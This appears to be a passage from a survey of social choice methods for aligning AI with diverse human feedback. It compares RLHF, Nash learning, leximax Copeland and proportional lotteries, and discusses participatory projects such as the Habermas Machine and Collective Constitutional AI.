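RLHF can do far worse when the trained model must stay close to its earlier behaviour. In one example, most comparisons are against a popular response C that the original model almost never produces. A large majority likes A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority loves B. B wins slightly more often against C than A does, so it gets a higher reward than A. Because the model can't move far enough from its earlier behaviour to produce C, RLHF chooses B, although A is worth far more on average. The loss in such cases grows exponentially with $\beta$, while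 Nash learning keeps the same guarantee.

This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when the compared responses differ greatly from what the model normally produces. When the responses are similar to the model's usual output, Gölz and colleagues don't settle how much RLHF can lose, but their lower bound of about $\beta$ still applies.

### Leximax Copeland

Some developers will still want a reward model, which can score any new response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes a way to fit a linear reward without violating the Pareto property on the responses people ranked. The rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto*, builds a ranking from the top:

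1. Find the responses that some linear reward could rank first while respecting every unanimous preference.
2. Of these, put the one with the most head-to-head wins first.
3. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled.

The final ranking always respects unanimous preferences. When the head-to-head majority results form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the final ranking matches it. A response that more than half the voters rank first comes first, and the top response stays first if a voter moves it up their ballot.

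The Pareto condition has to be added because Copeland treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. The limits of a linear reward may force the rule to reverse some majority preference, and a rule that uses only the winner of each pair cannot always avoid reversing a unanimous one.

When a linear reward can produce any ranking, the rule returns the ordinary Copeland ranking, so adding clones can change the winner. The rule also violates reinforcement for rankings. A linear version of Kemeny satisfies that axiom but violates the Pareto property.

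Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and did not train a model with it. Its guarantees cover only the responses that people ranked. Hollender and Kraiczy think guarantees should also cover responses nobody has compared. Their Pareto result does this when rewards are linear and the comparisons are evenly spread.

### Giving each group a share

When people are almost evenly split between two responses, RLHF and Nash learning both choose the more popular one every time, unless a penalty keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that each response's probability should reflect the share of people who rank it first.

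Pairwise comparisons put an upper limit on each of those shares but don't reveal the shares themselves. Nobody who prefers A to B can rank B first, so B's first-choice share cannot exceed its share of the vote in its worst head-to-head contest. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit. Without B2, the limits in the compulsory-voting example are 54% for A, 46% for B and 20% for C. The probabilities are therefore 45%, 38% and 17%, while the actual first-choice shares are 34%, 46% and 20%. With only two responses, the probabilities equal the first-choice shares.

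Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies monotonicity and the Pareto property. It cannot be Condorcet-consistent, because it must give some probability to every response that anyone ranks first. An adjustable version moves gradually from proportional shares towards minimax, which always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 77% for Nash learning and 60% for the proportional method. But RLHF and Nash learning gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen, while the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share. The results were similar when they trained a small language model on simulated people's favourite colours, although the proportional method then gave as little as 9% of a fair share.

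Near-copies are a serious problem for this method. Adding the second wording, B2, to the compulsory-voting example gives B and B2 a combined probability of 51%, up from B's 38%. A developer who generated more versions of B would increase their combined probability further.

Proportional shares also don't ensure that people receive the responses they prefer. In the example without B2, someone who ranks B first gets A or C most of the time. Varied answers suit requests for a story or a film, but users would find it strange if a system gave its opinion on compulsory voting one day and refused to discuss it the next.

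### Votes on AI behaviour

A few projects have used explicit voting rules to choose what an AI system says or does. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that people with different political views can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants answered yes-or-no questions such as "Should voting be compulsory?" and each wrote a few sentences explaining their view, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong.

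One language model then writes many candidate group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes this step as a simulated election. The system uses the Schulze rule to combine the predicted rankings. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants then rank and criticize the statements, see revised versions, and rank those to choose a winner.

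Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Schulze is a sensible choice because statements from one language model are likely to include near-copies. However, the experiment didn't compare Schulze with other voting rules, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

WeBuildAI used Borda to help 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decide which organizations should receive donated food. Each donation had hundreds of possible recipients, too many for anyone to rank every time, so the researchers instead learned a model of each stakeholder's preferences. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, report that the project had 18 such models, based on eight features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation.

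*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) reports that many stakeholders answered up to 100 comparisons, and that their models predicted about 90% of their choices. For each donation, the models rank the recipients and Borda combines the rankings. Borda's weakness with clones matters less here because the recipients are real organizations, and nobody can create more of them by rewording.

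In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each. The researchers dealt with clones by hand, merging similar statements. They ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns and multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement.

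This rule can rank statements differently from approval voting. Suppose one group contains 70% of the people and another 30%. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 72% approval overall but a consensus score of only 0.27. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42, so it ranks higher under this rule. The rule protects minorities, but only those that the sorting step identifies. A model trained on the chosen principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

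More recent projects have asked for people's views without giving them the final decision. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank possible responses to contested prompts, compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and then decided which changes to make. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines models contributed by different people into one system. It suggests that these models could vote on decisions, as in WeBuildAI, but the researchers kept control of the systems they tested.

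### Reasons not to choose one winner

Unlike most elections, an AI system can give different people different outcomes. Suppose half the users value only response A and the other half value only response B. A system that chooses between A and B with the same probabilities for everyone achieves half the maximum value on average, while one that can tell the two groups apart can give everyone the response they want. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this example to argue for using different lotteries for different groups.

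Training a separate lottery for each group works only if the groups don't overlap, because a user who is both a beginner and a doctor can receive only one response. Brodkey and colleagues therefore train a single model that takes all of a user's groups into account. With enough data, it achieves the Nash distortion bound within every listed group, even if each person makes only one comparison. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1, the best possible value.

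A test of this method used people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method requires developers to list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The result is encouraging, but coffee is an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to avoid a single winner. Developers can train several reward models, then show users a range of responses, let them choose a model, or pick one at random. But personalization can go too far if people see only answers that confirm what they already believe. Some responses also affect people other than the user, so some rules must apply to all users. For example, a personalized model should not help someone harass a neighbour just because it has learned that preference.

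Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give the best-known defence of using voting theory to select AI behaviour, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They advise developers to decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Their proposals include using a voting rule to combine people's rankings before training the reward model. They also propose modelling individual people and simulating their votes on new responses, as the Habermas Machine and WeBuildAI do. They consider independence of clones especially relevant to language models, but don't recommend one rule for every purpose. They also discuss building several AI systems for different groups.

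Seth Baum had already objected to this general approach in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020). Baum argues that society has no single combined view for an AI system to follow. Designers must first decide whose views count and how to measure them, and those decisions can matter more than the voting rule. The objection is strong against presenting the result as simply what the public wants, but weaker against Conitzer and co-authors, who ask developers to make these decisions explicitly.

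In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra uses impossibility theorems to argue that no democratic procedure can align one system with everyone. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups of users. Publishing the rule is good advice regardless of the theorems. But the theorems also apply to small groups whose members disagree about three or more options, so narrower systems avoid the problem only where they reduce disagreement.

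In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to using preferences in the first place. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, much as a doctor or a judge does, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Flattery would not be right for an assistant just because a majority enjoyed it. If the negotiations fail, the group may still need to vote, but on a short list of standards that people can read and discuss before ranking them. Someone must then judge whether each new response meets the standard, and people who agreed on the wording may disagree about that.
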